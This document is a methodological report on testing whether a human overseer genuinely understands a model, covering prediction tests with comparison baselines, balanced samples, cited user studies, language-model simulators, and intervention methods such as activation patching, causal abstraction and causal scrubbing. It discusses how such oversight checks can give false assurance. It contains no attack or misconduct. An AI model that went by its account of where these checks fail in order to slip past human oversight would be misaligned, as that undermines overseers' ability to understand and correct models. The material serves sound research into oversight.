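Predicting the model's outputs looks like the easiest of an overseer's claimed abilities to test. An examiner collects her predictions, runs the model and counts how often the two agree. But high agreement may not show that she understands the model, because developers mostly train models to do things that people can also do. Someone who has never heard of the negation claim can read a film review, judge whether it is positive, and usually agree with a good classifier. A useful test has to separate what the overseer knows about the model from what she knows about film reviews.

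### A closed-book procedure

An examiner can do most of this by giving the same test to people who lack the explanation.

1. The overseer writes down her claim, the inputs it covers and the number of errors it allows.
2. The examiner draws test inputs at random from records of ordinary use, or writes them herself. The target model has no part in choosing them, and the overseer has seen neither them nor close variants of them.
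3. A comparison group predicts the model's output for each input. These people have seen the same examples of the model's behaviour as the overseer, but not the explanation. Their score is the baseline.
4. The overseer predicts the outputs for the same inputs, without access to the target model, its explanations or tools built from it.
5. The examiner subtracts the baseline from the overseer's score and counts only the difference as evidence that the explanation taught her something.

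The overseer may bring her own written claim, including a list of word scores, because she fixed it before the test and can't tailor it to the test inputs. She may not bring anything that the model or a tool produced about those inputs. She must answer every item, even when her claim gives no prediction. The negation claim gives none when the word scores add up to zero, so she has to guess on those sentences, and her score will reflect that gap in her claim.

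Researchers who want to evaluate a type of explanation, rather than a person who already has one, can test the same people before and after they see the explanation. This takes fewer people than testing separate groups, but practice may account for part of the gain.

Many chatbots choose words partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently on two runs. The examiner should run each input several times to measure how consistent the model is. If it gives its most common answer 90% of the time, even someone who understood it perfectly would predict only about 90% of its answers correctly.

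Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured two kinds of prediction that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had proposed in 2017. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input, which tests whether she can say what would change the output.

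If the examiner is careless, a participant can pass either test without understanding the model. Many explanations reveal the model's output. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one input, displays the probability that the model assigned to its prediction. If an examiner shows the LIME explanation of a test item and asks for the output, the participant only has to read it off. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same items for explaining and for testing. In a counterfactual test, a participant can do well by repeating the original output whenever the edit looks small. The examiner should therefore include enough edits that change the output, and mix them with edits that look just as important but don't change it.

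### Agreeing with the model by solving its task

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 items correctly. If a person labels all 100 correctly and we count her labels as predictions of the classifier's, she scores 90% without knowing anything about the classifier.

The examiner can remove this advantage by drawing half of the test items from the model's right answers and half from its errors. Let *a* be the share of the model's right answers that a person predicts, and *e* the share of its errors that she predicts. Her score is then

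(*a* + *e*) / 2.

Someone who merely solves the task has *a* = 1 and *e* = 0, so her score falls to 50%. To reach 70% she needs *a* + *e* = 1.4, and since *a* can't exceed 1, she has to match at least 40% of the model's errors.

| Person | Ordinary sample (90 right, 10 wrong) | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task perfectly | 90% | 50% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Solves the task and foresees 40% of the errors | 94% | 70% |
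| Foresees every output | 100% | 100% |

Foreseeing 40% of the errors adds only 4 points to the overseer's score on the ordinary sample, which could easily be luck, but adds 20 on the balanced sample. However, flipping a coin gives the same balanced score as being a perfect solver, so the examiner should also report *a* and *e* separately. She should not present the balanced score as the overseer's accuracy in ordinary use, which for this classifier would be 0.9*a* + 0.1*e*.

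Balancing a sample requires knowing which of the model's answers are wrong. This is easy for film reviews but may be impossible for the tasks where people most need a model's help. Even with a balanced sample, people who know nothing about the model can predict some of its errors, because people and models often find the same items hard. For example, a hasty reader and a sentiment classifier may both take a sarcastic review at face value, so the reader correctly predicts the classifier's error by making the same one. The comparison group is therefore still necessary.

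When the overseer has a precise claim, the examiner can also pick items on which the claim and common sense disagree. The negation claim mostly predicts the label that any reader would give. But under the claim, a negation reverses the scores of the words after it up to the next punctuation mark, so "The film is not clever but it is funny" scores −1 − 2 = −3. The overseer therefore has to predict a negative label where most readers would say positive. If the classifier does label such sentences negative, she has correctly predicted labels that she would have got wrong by relying on reading skill alone.

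### How many items the test needs

A short test can't detect a moderate gain. Suppose the baseline is *p*₁ = 60% and the examiner wants to detect a rise to *p*₂ = 70%. The usual approximation for the number of predictions needed in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing the gain if it is real. With these numbers, *n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353 items. At half a minute per item, that takes about three hours with the explanation and another three without it. Detecting a gain of 5 points would take about four times as many items.

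It helps to test the same overseer on the same items before and after she sees the explanation, because the examiner can then ignore items on which her answer did not change. If the explanation moves 20% of her answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong, about 230 items are enough to detect the improvement. But the result applies only to that overseer. To learn whether the explanation helps people in general, the examiner has to test many people, no matter how many items each one answers.

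### What people have scored

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected over 2,100 of their predictions about two classifiers. One classifier judged excerpts of film reviews, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the model's output for the new inputs again. They could not look at the examples while predicting. The test items were balanced between the model's right and wrong answers.

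Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.7% of the model's outputs for film reviews and 70.7% for income. Of the five types of explanation, LIME raised accuracy on income by 11.3 percentage points (± 8.8). Explanations that point to the most similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (± 8.6). No type clearly helped with the film reviews, and the students' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them in the counterfactual tests.

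The evidence is weak even for the two successes. The study reports 20 comparisons, covering five types of explanation on two kinds of data in two kinds of test. If no explanation had helped, about one of the 20 would still have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance, and two did. The failures are not conclusive either. With roughly 190 predictions per comparison, the study would have missed a real 10-point gain more than 40% of the time.

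Kim, Meister and colleagues (*HIVE*, 2022) ran 19 studies of image classifiers with 50 crowd workers each. In one task, participants saw a photo and four candidate predictions, each with a heatmap marking the parts of the image that counted towards it, and tried to pick the prediction the model had made. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers removed the class names, and in many studies used bird species that few people can tell apart, so that participants couldn't answer just by recognising the object.

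| Images and heatmap method | Identified the model's output when it was right | Identified it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, GradCAM | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds, BagNet | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| Everyday objects, GradCAM | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| Everyday objects, BagNet | 46.8% | 34.0% |

This test was easier than a closed-book one because participants had the explanations in front of them. BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap shows the most evidence, so they only had to pick the reddest of four heatmaps, but they still did badly. In a separate task, where participants judged one bird prediction at a time, those who saw GradCAM heatmaps accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. As with the illusion of explanatory depth, participants rated their understanding lower after seeing their scores, with the average falling from 3.8 to 3.5 (3 means fair and 4 means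 good).

Chatbots can explain themselves in words, which might be more useful than a heatmap. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested such explanations with 28 volunteers and GPT-4. Volunteers saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the new version. They then predicted it again after seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The researchers changed the questions in seven ways, for example by adding relevant facts, swapping "all" for "some", or altering an assumption.

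Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth count the accuracy gain as an improvement, but it amounts to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If the two phases were separate samples of that size, chance alone could make their accuracy differ by up to 5 points. The rise in confidence is much less likely to be due to chance. An overseer who reads a model's explanations may become much more confident in her predictions without becoming much more accurate.

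For questions with an altered assumption, people's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 was 36% without explanations and 40% with them. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so people apparently had a definite but mistaken idea of how GPT-4 handles such questions, and the explanations barely corrected it.

The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. Explanations seemed to help when they contained a criterion that GPT-4 then applied to the new question, but they misled volunteers when they contained a persuasive detail that did not decide the answer. For example, one volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

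### Why a language model is a poor substitute for the overseer

Researchers who want to compare many types of explanation often use language models as the test-takers. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings this way for about $7. One of the HIVE studies cost $70 for 50 people, which is still affordable, but designing a study for people takes much more effort.

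In ConSim, a language model called the simulator is tested on how well it predicts a classifier's output. It receives a description of the task, sometimes with a general explanation of the classifier, and then examples with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with an explanation of each. It then predicts the classifier's output for new inputs, which come without explanations. The explanations describe concepts that researchers have extracted from the classifier's activations, and each concept is represented by words that activate it. The ConSim paper found that the extraction methods ranked consistently across different simulators, and presented the results as an approximation that could justify later studies with people.

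In September 2026, two of its authors and new colleagues published a replication that casts doubt on what the scores mean. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gave simulators only the task and the class names, with no examples or explanations. On samples balanced between the classifier's right and wrong answers, the simulators still scored above 70% on several data sets. By the arithmetic above, they matched at least 40% of the errors of a classifier they knew nothing about, presumably because they found the same items difficult.

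Adding explanations made little difference. One method for extracting concepts described the class "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth". On a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, simulators averaged 71.2% with either method. On IMDB film reviews, they gave the correct label almost every time, whatever else they had seen. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues infer that simulators mostly solve the task directly, though they don't claim that simulators ignore explanations entirely. Explanations helped more when the task was hard, for instance when the classes included both anger and annoyance.

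To prevent this, ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_1" so that the simulator can't answer from general knowledge. The replication tested this with a deliberately worthless explanation that names the predicted class but contains nothing about how the classifier recognises it. For instance, it links "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon". This explanation outranked every real method, because once it revealed what the labels meant, the simulator could use general knowledge again. Deleting the class names from explanations would not fully solve the problem, because synonyms reveal them too. The same could happen with a person. If an examiner renames the sentiment classifier's labels A and B, an explanation that mentions "good" and "funny" as evidence for A reveals which label means positive.

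Poché, Jourdan and colleagues recommend testing on a larger share of the classifier's errors and on new or difficult tasks, and including a label-leaking explanation in every comparison where the labels are hidden. They also recommend using several simulators, preferring the more capable ones, reporting each one's results separately, and repeating the experiment enough times to estimate effect sizes reliably. Except for the advice about simulators, these recommendations would also improve tests of people.

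Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at solving the task without one, so the problem would not necessarily disappear.

Hong and Roth (2026) used another control in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They gave a language model the chain of thought that a Llama model had written for one question about a passage, and asked it to predict Llama's answer to another. Seeing the chain of thought raised the share of exact matches by 24.0 points. When they used the same chains of thought to predict other models' answers, the share still rose by 18.2 points on average. So roughly three quarters of the gain seems to have come from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model's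 answers. An examiner could use the same control by giving the comparison group an explanation written by a different model, and crediting the overseer only with her improvement over that group.

The study of GPT-4's self-explanations also compared language models with people. On a larger set of questions, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 31 points on average and of a stronger one by about 15, against 2 points for the volunteers. Part of the difference may be because the language models could decline to guess when they thought the answer didn't follow. But on questions that people had also answered, the language model made the same yes/no prediction as people only about 60% of the time. A researcher who had relied on it would have judged self-explanations much more favourably. Language models are useful for discarding bad explanations before a study with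 people, but their scores don't show that an overseer understands the model.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess provides an impressive case of people learning from a machine and then taking a test without it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal states and taught them to four top grandmasters. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

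Bau Lab's *Week 10*, a set of course notes, outlines the method. The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separate positions where a concept is present from positions where it is absent. They kept only concepts that were teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if another chess program could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones, and novel if it was largely missing from human games. The grandmasters solved a set of positions that illustrated the concepts, studied examples, and then solved new positions involving the same concepts.

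All four did better after the learning phase. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) think this suggests that the concepts lie "at the frontier of human understanding". They call the study small and preliminary, and the result a proof of concept.

The test avoids several of the problems above. The players faced new positions and were scored on their moves rather than on their opinion of the lesson. The concepts were unfamiliar enough that even a world champion had something to learn. But all four players received the teaching, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from just getting used to this kind of puzzle. With only four players, the average gain is also a poor guide to how much others would gain.

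An overseer also can't tell from these scores whether a player learned to predict AlphaZero or just got better at chess. The solutions came from AlphaZero, so a player's score measures how well she predicts its choices. But AlphaZero is the stronger player, and anyone who improves at chess will tend to agree with it more often. The same problem arises, at a much lower level of skill, when a person predicts a classifier by solving its task herself. The study is good evidence that people can learn chess from a machine's internal states, which was its aim. To test whether they had learned to predict AlphaZero in particular, an examiner would need positions where it blunders, or where several moves are equally good and it consistently prefers one.

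### Searching for questions the overseer can't answer

A random sample of inputs contains mostly ordinary ones, so an overseer may do well on it without facing a difficult case. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) suggest a much stricter standard in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They measure how much step-by-step computation a model can do between points that people can read, so they must decide which points are readable. A point might be a written reasoning step or an activation translated into text. They propose that people fully understand a point only if they can answer any question about it.

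Nobody can ask every question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend searching for one that people can't answer. The examiner has to know the true answer some other way. She might secretly add a hint to half of the prompts and ask the overseer which prompts contained one.

She also has to know that the information is there. If an overseer studies the sentiment classifier's activations and can't tell who wrote the review, she has failed only if the activations identify the author. An examiner could check this by training a probe to pick out the author from the activations. If the probe reliably succeeds and the overseer can't, she is missing something in the activations. Without this condition, an examiner could make anyone fail by asking about things the model never represented.

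In a prediction test, the same approach means looking for inputs that the overseer claims she can predict but is likely to get wrong. The overseer of the sentiment classifier excluded sentences with "not only" from her claim, but not sentences with "not just". For "The film is not just funny", her rule gives −2 and a negative label, which is probably a mistake. An examiner looking for failures would think of this phrase within minutes, though it might not appear in a random sample of 350 sentences.

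An overseer can fail this standard but never conclusively pass it, because she might get the next question wrong. Answering every question correctly also means little if the examiner was unimaginative. Almost any overseer of a large model would fail quickly, so I would not make passing a condition of approval. But the questions an overseer gets wrong show where she needs to narrow her claim. In practice, researchers usually have language models answer the questions because people are slow, and the results then have the weaknesses described above.

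Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that someone may understand each intermediate state and still not know how the model got from one to the next. Some language models write by repeatedly revising a whole draft. If one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", anyone can see that the model's best guess has changed, but neither draft contains the reason.

### Correct predictions for the wrong reason

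Test sentences that rule out one alternative to the negation claim may not rule out another. Suppose the classifier has no general way of reversing sentiment, but has learned "not good", "not funny" and a few hundred other phrases separately, each with its own score. Its labels would match the negation claim on those phrases. They would differ from it only when "not" precedes a word that it rarely or never preceded in the training data, so test sentences from the same source may never reveal the difference. An examiner who could look inside the classifier and remove the supposed reversal mechanism would be more likely to find the difference.

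Even when an explanation is right about common inputs, it may be wrong about rare ones that a random test is unlikely to include. If an overseer predicts 350 random outputs without a mistake, her true error rate could still be almost 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the model does something strange on one input in 10,000, a random test of 350 items has only a 3.4% chance of including such an input. The examiner would need about 30,000 items to raise that chance to 95%. She can find some rare cases sooner by editing inputs or searching for hard questions, but only cases she thinks of.

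## Testing an explanation by changing the model's internals

An examiner can test whether the sentiment classifier has a general way of reversing sentiment or has only learned phrases such as "not terrible" one by one. She changes one of its internal states while it runs and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

Suppose the classifier labels both "The ending was funny" and "The plot was not terrible" as positive. One specific version of the negation claim is that a single direction in the third layer's activations carries the reversal. To test this, the examiner can copy that part of the activation from the second sentence into the first. If the claim is right, the classifier should reverse "funny" and label the first sentence negative. If the direction only carries the information that "not terrible" is praise, the label should stay positive. Both explanations fit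 the labels of the original sentences, so the swap is needed to distinguish them. It is also a demanding test of the negation claim, because nobody would otherwise expect combining two positive sentences to produce a negative label.

Networks are unusually easy to experiment on. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), researchers can measure and change every number in a network exactly, which they can't do with the weather, an economy or a brain.

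### Activation patching

The standard technique is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

1. The examiner runs the model on this clean prompt and saves its activations.
2. She runs it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one key fact, "The Colosseum is in", and records the output.
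3. She runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the activation of one component with the value she saved in step 1.
4. She measures how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. She repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other components she is interested in.

For the measurement, Zhang and Nanda recommend logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next word before it converts them into probabilities. Let *D* be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", with a number to show which of the first three steps it comes from. The effect of the patch is

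(*D*₃ − *D*₂) / (*D*₁ − *D*₂).

If *D* is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after the patch, the effect is 6/8, which means that patching the component restored three quarters of the difference.

Patching can only reveal parts of the model that behave differently on the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Patching between an English and an Italian sentence about the Colosseum locates the parts that deal with which language is used, while patching between sentences about the Colosseum and the Louvre locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Neither experiment would find a component that detects that the answer should be a place, because that is true of every prompt.

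The direction of copying also affects what is tested. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies "Nobel" to the position of the next word, where a neuron responds to the two words together by producing "Prize". In a run on random words, restoring the neuron's clean activation produces "Prize", but restoring the earlier component's does nothing because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting that component in a clean run does remove the answer, so an examiner who tested only for sufficiency would wrongly dismiss it.

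Testing only whether a component is necessary can also be misleading. If two components can each do a job alone, damaging one has no effect. Some components start doing a job only when another is disrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component looked much less important than it was.

Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its key words, instead of substituting other words. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers where a version of GPT-2 recalls facts, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as substitution did. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reaches on real text, though they don't claim that results from noise are illusory. Substituting real words seems safer for an overseer's claim about ordinary use.

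### Replacing Texas with California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses interventions to test how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin", but it might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

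The researchers traced which features contributed to the answer and grouped the ones with related meanings. On their account, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effect of any intervention, so they couldn't adjust either to suit the results.

The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that prepare the model to name a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. Finally, they ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the original Dallas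 prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

If the model had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing "Texas" with "California" should not have made it answer "Sacramento". It may still have such a link, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step reasoning exists alongside shortcuts. In some cases where the replacement was not a US state, they had to activate the new features more strongly. An examiner should ask how strong each intervention was, since activating "California" strongly enough might produce "Sacramento" even in a model that normally answers some other way.

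Another limit is that the explanation describes a substitute model, which could match Claude's outputs while working differently inside. Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of Claude that process each word position separately. Its 30 million features are often easier to interpret than Claude's neurons. The team took the information about which words draw on which others directly from Claude, and added correction terms for the transcoder's errors. Šekrst and Geld compare the substitute model to a model organism in biology, where researchers study a convenient species and assume that another is similar.

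But Claude itself gave the answer "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld argue that if the substitute misrepresented Claude, it would tend to predict effects that didn't appear in Claude's output. They conclude that the intervention reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features the researchers changed still came from the substitute. Even so, they treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for judging natural language autoencoders, a newer tool that describes activations in English.

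An examiner should give most weight to changes in the output. Lindsey and colleagues regard the model's output as the most important evidence because, given how they applied their changes, some effects on other features had to match the explanation whether or not it was true of Claude. They also report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The Dallas result is good evidence about one prompt, but an overseer can't assume that Claude answers other questions the same way.

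### Scoring an explanation by its swaps

One successful swap could be luck, so an examiner needs a way to score a whole explanation. Causal abstraction provides one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues consider a simple account a faithful summary of a network's detailed computation when, roughly, the account and the network respond in the same way to matching interventions.

To apply this, the examiner writes the explanation as a small program with named variables, and states which part of the network corresponds to each variable. She then performs interchange interventions. For each one she picks two inputs, a base and a source. In the program, she sets one variable to the value it has for the source and works out the output for the base. In the network, she copies the corresponding activation from the source run into the base run. With *P*(*b*, *s*) for the program's output, *N*(*b*, *s*) for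 the network's, and *n* possible inputs, the interchange intervention accuracy is

(1/*n*²) × Σ [*P*(*b*, *s*) = *N*(*b*, *s*)].

The bracket is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they don't, and the sum runs over all *n*² ordered pairs. When there are too many pairs, the examiner takes a random sample. Recent work such as *PLOT* (2026) still uses this score.

A network can get every output right and still fail. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe one with two inputs, *p* and *q*, which are each 1 or 0. It should output "true" only when both are 1. It computes

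*h*₁ = 0.45*p* + 0.05*q* and *h*₂ = 0.05*p* + 0.5*q*

and outputs "true" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right. The explanation to be tested is that *h*₁ stands for *p* and *h*₂ for *q*. Take a base in which both inputs are 1 and a source in which only *p* is. Since *p* is the same in both, copying *h*₁ should change nothing. But *h*₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.45, the sum drops to exactly 1, and the output becomes "false". Swaps of this kind fail in 6 of the 32 possible cases, which gives a score of 81.25%. The explanation ignores the small influence of *q* on *h*₁, and no test of outputs could have revealed the mistake.

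For the negation claim, the program needs two variables: the total of the word scores before any reversal, and whether the sentence has a negator. The examiner tests the second, which should correspond to a direction *v* in the third layer. She changes only the activation's component along *v*. If that component is 0.2 for "The ending was funny" and 3.1 for "The plot was not terrible", she adds 2.9 times *v* to the first sentence's activation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines the accuracy score for directions like this, which are spread over many neurons.

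Four sentences allow 16 swaps. The table gives the label the claim predicts for each. Suppose the classifier gives the predicted label in every case except the two marked "fails", where it gives a negative label.

| Base sentence | Source: "The ending was funny" | Source: "The film was not good" | Source: "The plot was terrible" | Source: "The plot was not terrible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The ending was funny" | positive | negative | positive | negative |
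| "The film was not good" | positive | negative | positive | negative |
| "The plot was terrible" | negative | positive (fails) | negative | positive (fails) |
| "The plot was not terrible" | negative | positive | negative | positive |

The score is 14/16, or 87.5%, but a direction with no effect on the label would score 50%, because the claim predicts no change in 8 of the 16 swaps. In four of those, a sentence receives its own state, and in the other four, both sentences have a negator or neither does. The examiner should separately report the eight swaps that should change the label, where the claim is right six times and a direction with no effect would score zero. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate, so she has to choose them and defend her choice.

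Both failures involve adding a reversal to "The plot was terrible", whereas removing the reversal from "The plot was not terrible" works. The overseer's claim is therefore incomplete. The direction is necessary for reversing "terrible" but not sufficient, so the classifier must also handle "not terrible" in some other way.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020) reports a real test of a similar claim. It studied how BERT, an early language model, decides whether one sentence follows from another. If someone is holding a pug, it follows that they are holding a dog. With "not", the inference is reversed, so if someone is not holding a dog, it follows that they are not holding a pug. The claim was that BERT stores which of the two words is more general, then reverses the relation if there is a "not".

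BERT had already passed a demanding test of its outputs, which used words that had not appeared in negated sentences during its training for the task. Probes could also detect the relation between the words at 34 of the 36 places examined, though this didn't show that BERT used the relation. The researchers then picked one place and swapped activations there for every pair of examples, about 7 million swaps. They searched for groups of examples in which every swap had the predicted effect, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be less than 0.00000001.

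The match is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. But the largest group covers less than 4% of the roughly 2,600 examples that make up the 7 million pairs. The search could have missed larger groups, and BERT may store the relation in different places for different inputs. In general, a low score may only mean that the examiner looked in the wrong place, a problem that Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* also raises. An overseer who relied on BERT's outputs would have claimed far more than these swaps could confirm.

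### Causal scrubbing

The most informative interchange interventions change something that ought to affect the output. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) does the reverse, replacing everything that ought not to affect it. The examiner again writes the explanation as a program and matches its variables to parts of the network. She then follows an algorithm:

1. Pick an input at random and start from the output.
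2. For each part that feeds into the output and matters according to the explanation, pick another input that gives the corresponding variable the same value.
3. Take all the parts that don't matter according to the explanation from one random input.
4. Work backwards through the parts chosen in step 2, replacing whatever feeds into them in the same way, until reaching the input.
5. Repeat for many inputs and compare the network's average performance with its normal performance.

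Suppose the input is "The film was not good". The examiner can take the word total from "The ending was funny", because its total is also +2, and the reversal from "The plot was not terrible". Everything else can come from a random review. If the negation claim is right, the classifier should still give a negative label.

Redwood Research tried this on a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. On their scale, 100% was the network's normal performance and 0% was its performance when they shuffled the correct answers at random. They had one claim about which components feed into the answer and two more detailed claims about how those components get their information. Adding one of the detailed claims gave a score of 88% and adding the other gave 84%, but adding both gave 72%. A more detailed explanation permits more replacements and so has more chances to fail. An examiner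 therefore can't conclude from a higher score alone that a vague explanation is better than a precise one. The claim that every part of the network matters in every respect would permit no replacements and score 100%.

They also tested a common explanation of how a small language model continues repeated patterns, such as predicting B after A when "A B" appeared earlier in the text. The simple version of the explanation recovered only 35% of the model's performance. A version that allowed information to travel by several additional routes recovered 86%.

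Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later commented that such results led his team to abandon interpretability. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and suspected that one reason few people adopted causal scrubbing was that it made their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that researchers had used it successfully on many tiny models, and that the explanation of the clock-arithmetic network held up well. Neither comment gives an overseer much reason to expect a detailed explanation of a large model to score well.

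### Testing a circuit

An overseer may claim that a small part of a model, called a circuit, produces a particular behavior. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) set out three tests for such a claim. The paper studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between word positions. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, it scored the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

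The proposed circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The three tests of the circuit are:

- *Faithfulness*, which here has a narrower meaning than in the rest of this report. The circuit should perform the task as well as the whole model when the examiner knocks out everything else.
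- *Completeness*. The circuit should contain everything the model uses for the task.
- *Minimality*. The circuit should contain nothing that is irrelevant to the task.

Completeness needs its own test because GPT-2 has backup heads that copy the right name only when the usual heads are knocked out. A circuit without these backups could be faithful, but it would fail if an examiner removed the usual heads from both the circuit and the model, while the model would still copy the name. The published circuit did better than a simpler faithful circuit, though it still failed the most demanding tests. Researchers can also miss important heads by testing them one at a time. When Zhang and Nanda patched individual heads on this task and measured the difference in logits, they detected only one of the three main heads that copy the name.

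The scores also depend on how the researchers knocked out a component. Setting its output to zero gave noisy results in GPT-2, perhaps because later components rely on its average value. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name appeared twice and keeps the rest.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies six such choices, including whether to remove components or the connections between them, what to put in their place, and whether to make the change at every word position. No two of the earlier methods it compares make all six choices the same way, so a faithfulness score means little without the method used to compute it. An overseer who believes her circuit explains the model's behavior should state which method she considers right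 before anyone computes the score, and report the results of other methods alongside it.

Circuits may include unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined published circuits and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well those two approximated the model.

A circuit may also fit only the kind of sentence researchers used to find it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an automatically discovered circuit for GPT-2's name task had a faithfulness of 0.07 on the two-person sentences used to find it. Faithfulness fell to −0.41 when the sentences contained filler and to −0.62 when they mentioned a third person. The circuit was poor to begin with, so the drop is weak evidence about good circuits. The overseer should still state which sentences her circuit covers, as she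 does for a claim about outputs.

### How a wrong explanation can pass

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described how a swap can have the predicted effect through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. As an invented example, suppose the classifier's third layer contains two numbers, *u* and *d*. The first is 2 when the sentence has a negator and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary sentence, but would flip the label if it reached 1. The classifier reverses sentiment somewhere else.

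An overseer searching for a direction that controls the label might choose the diagonal between *u* and *d*. The pair (*u*, *d*) is (2, 0) for "The plot was not terrible" and (0, 0) for "The ending was funny". Copying the component along the diagonal from the first sentence into the second changes the second sentence's pair to (1, 1). Its *d* is now 1, and the label turns negative, as her claim predicts, even though the classifier doesn't normally use either number to handle negation.

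An examiner can catch this by copying both numbers in full. The second sentence then gets (2, 0), and because *d* is still 0, its label doesn't change. She can also compare the altered activation, (1, 1), with those that ordinary sentences produce, and it resembles none of them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this argument's definition of an illusion was too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. If they are right, failing such a check doesn't always refute an explanation. The reply doesn't rule out the invented case above, though, and copying both numbers takes the examiner very little work.

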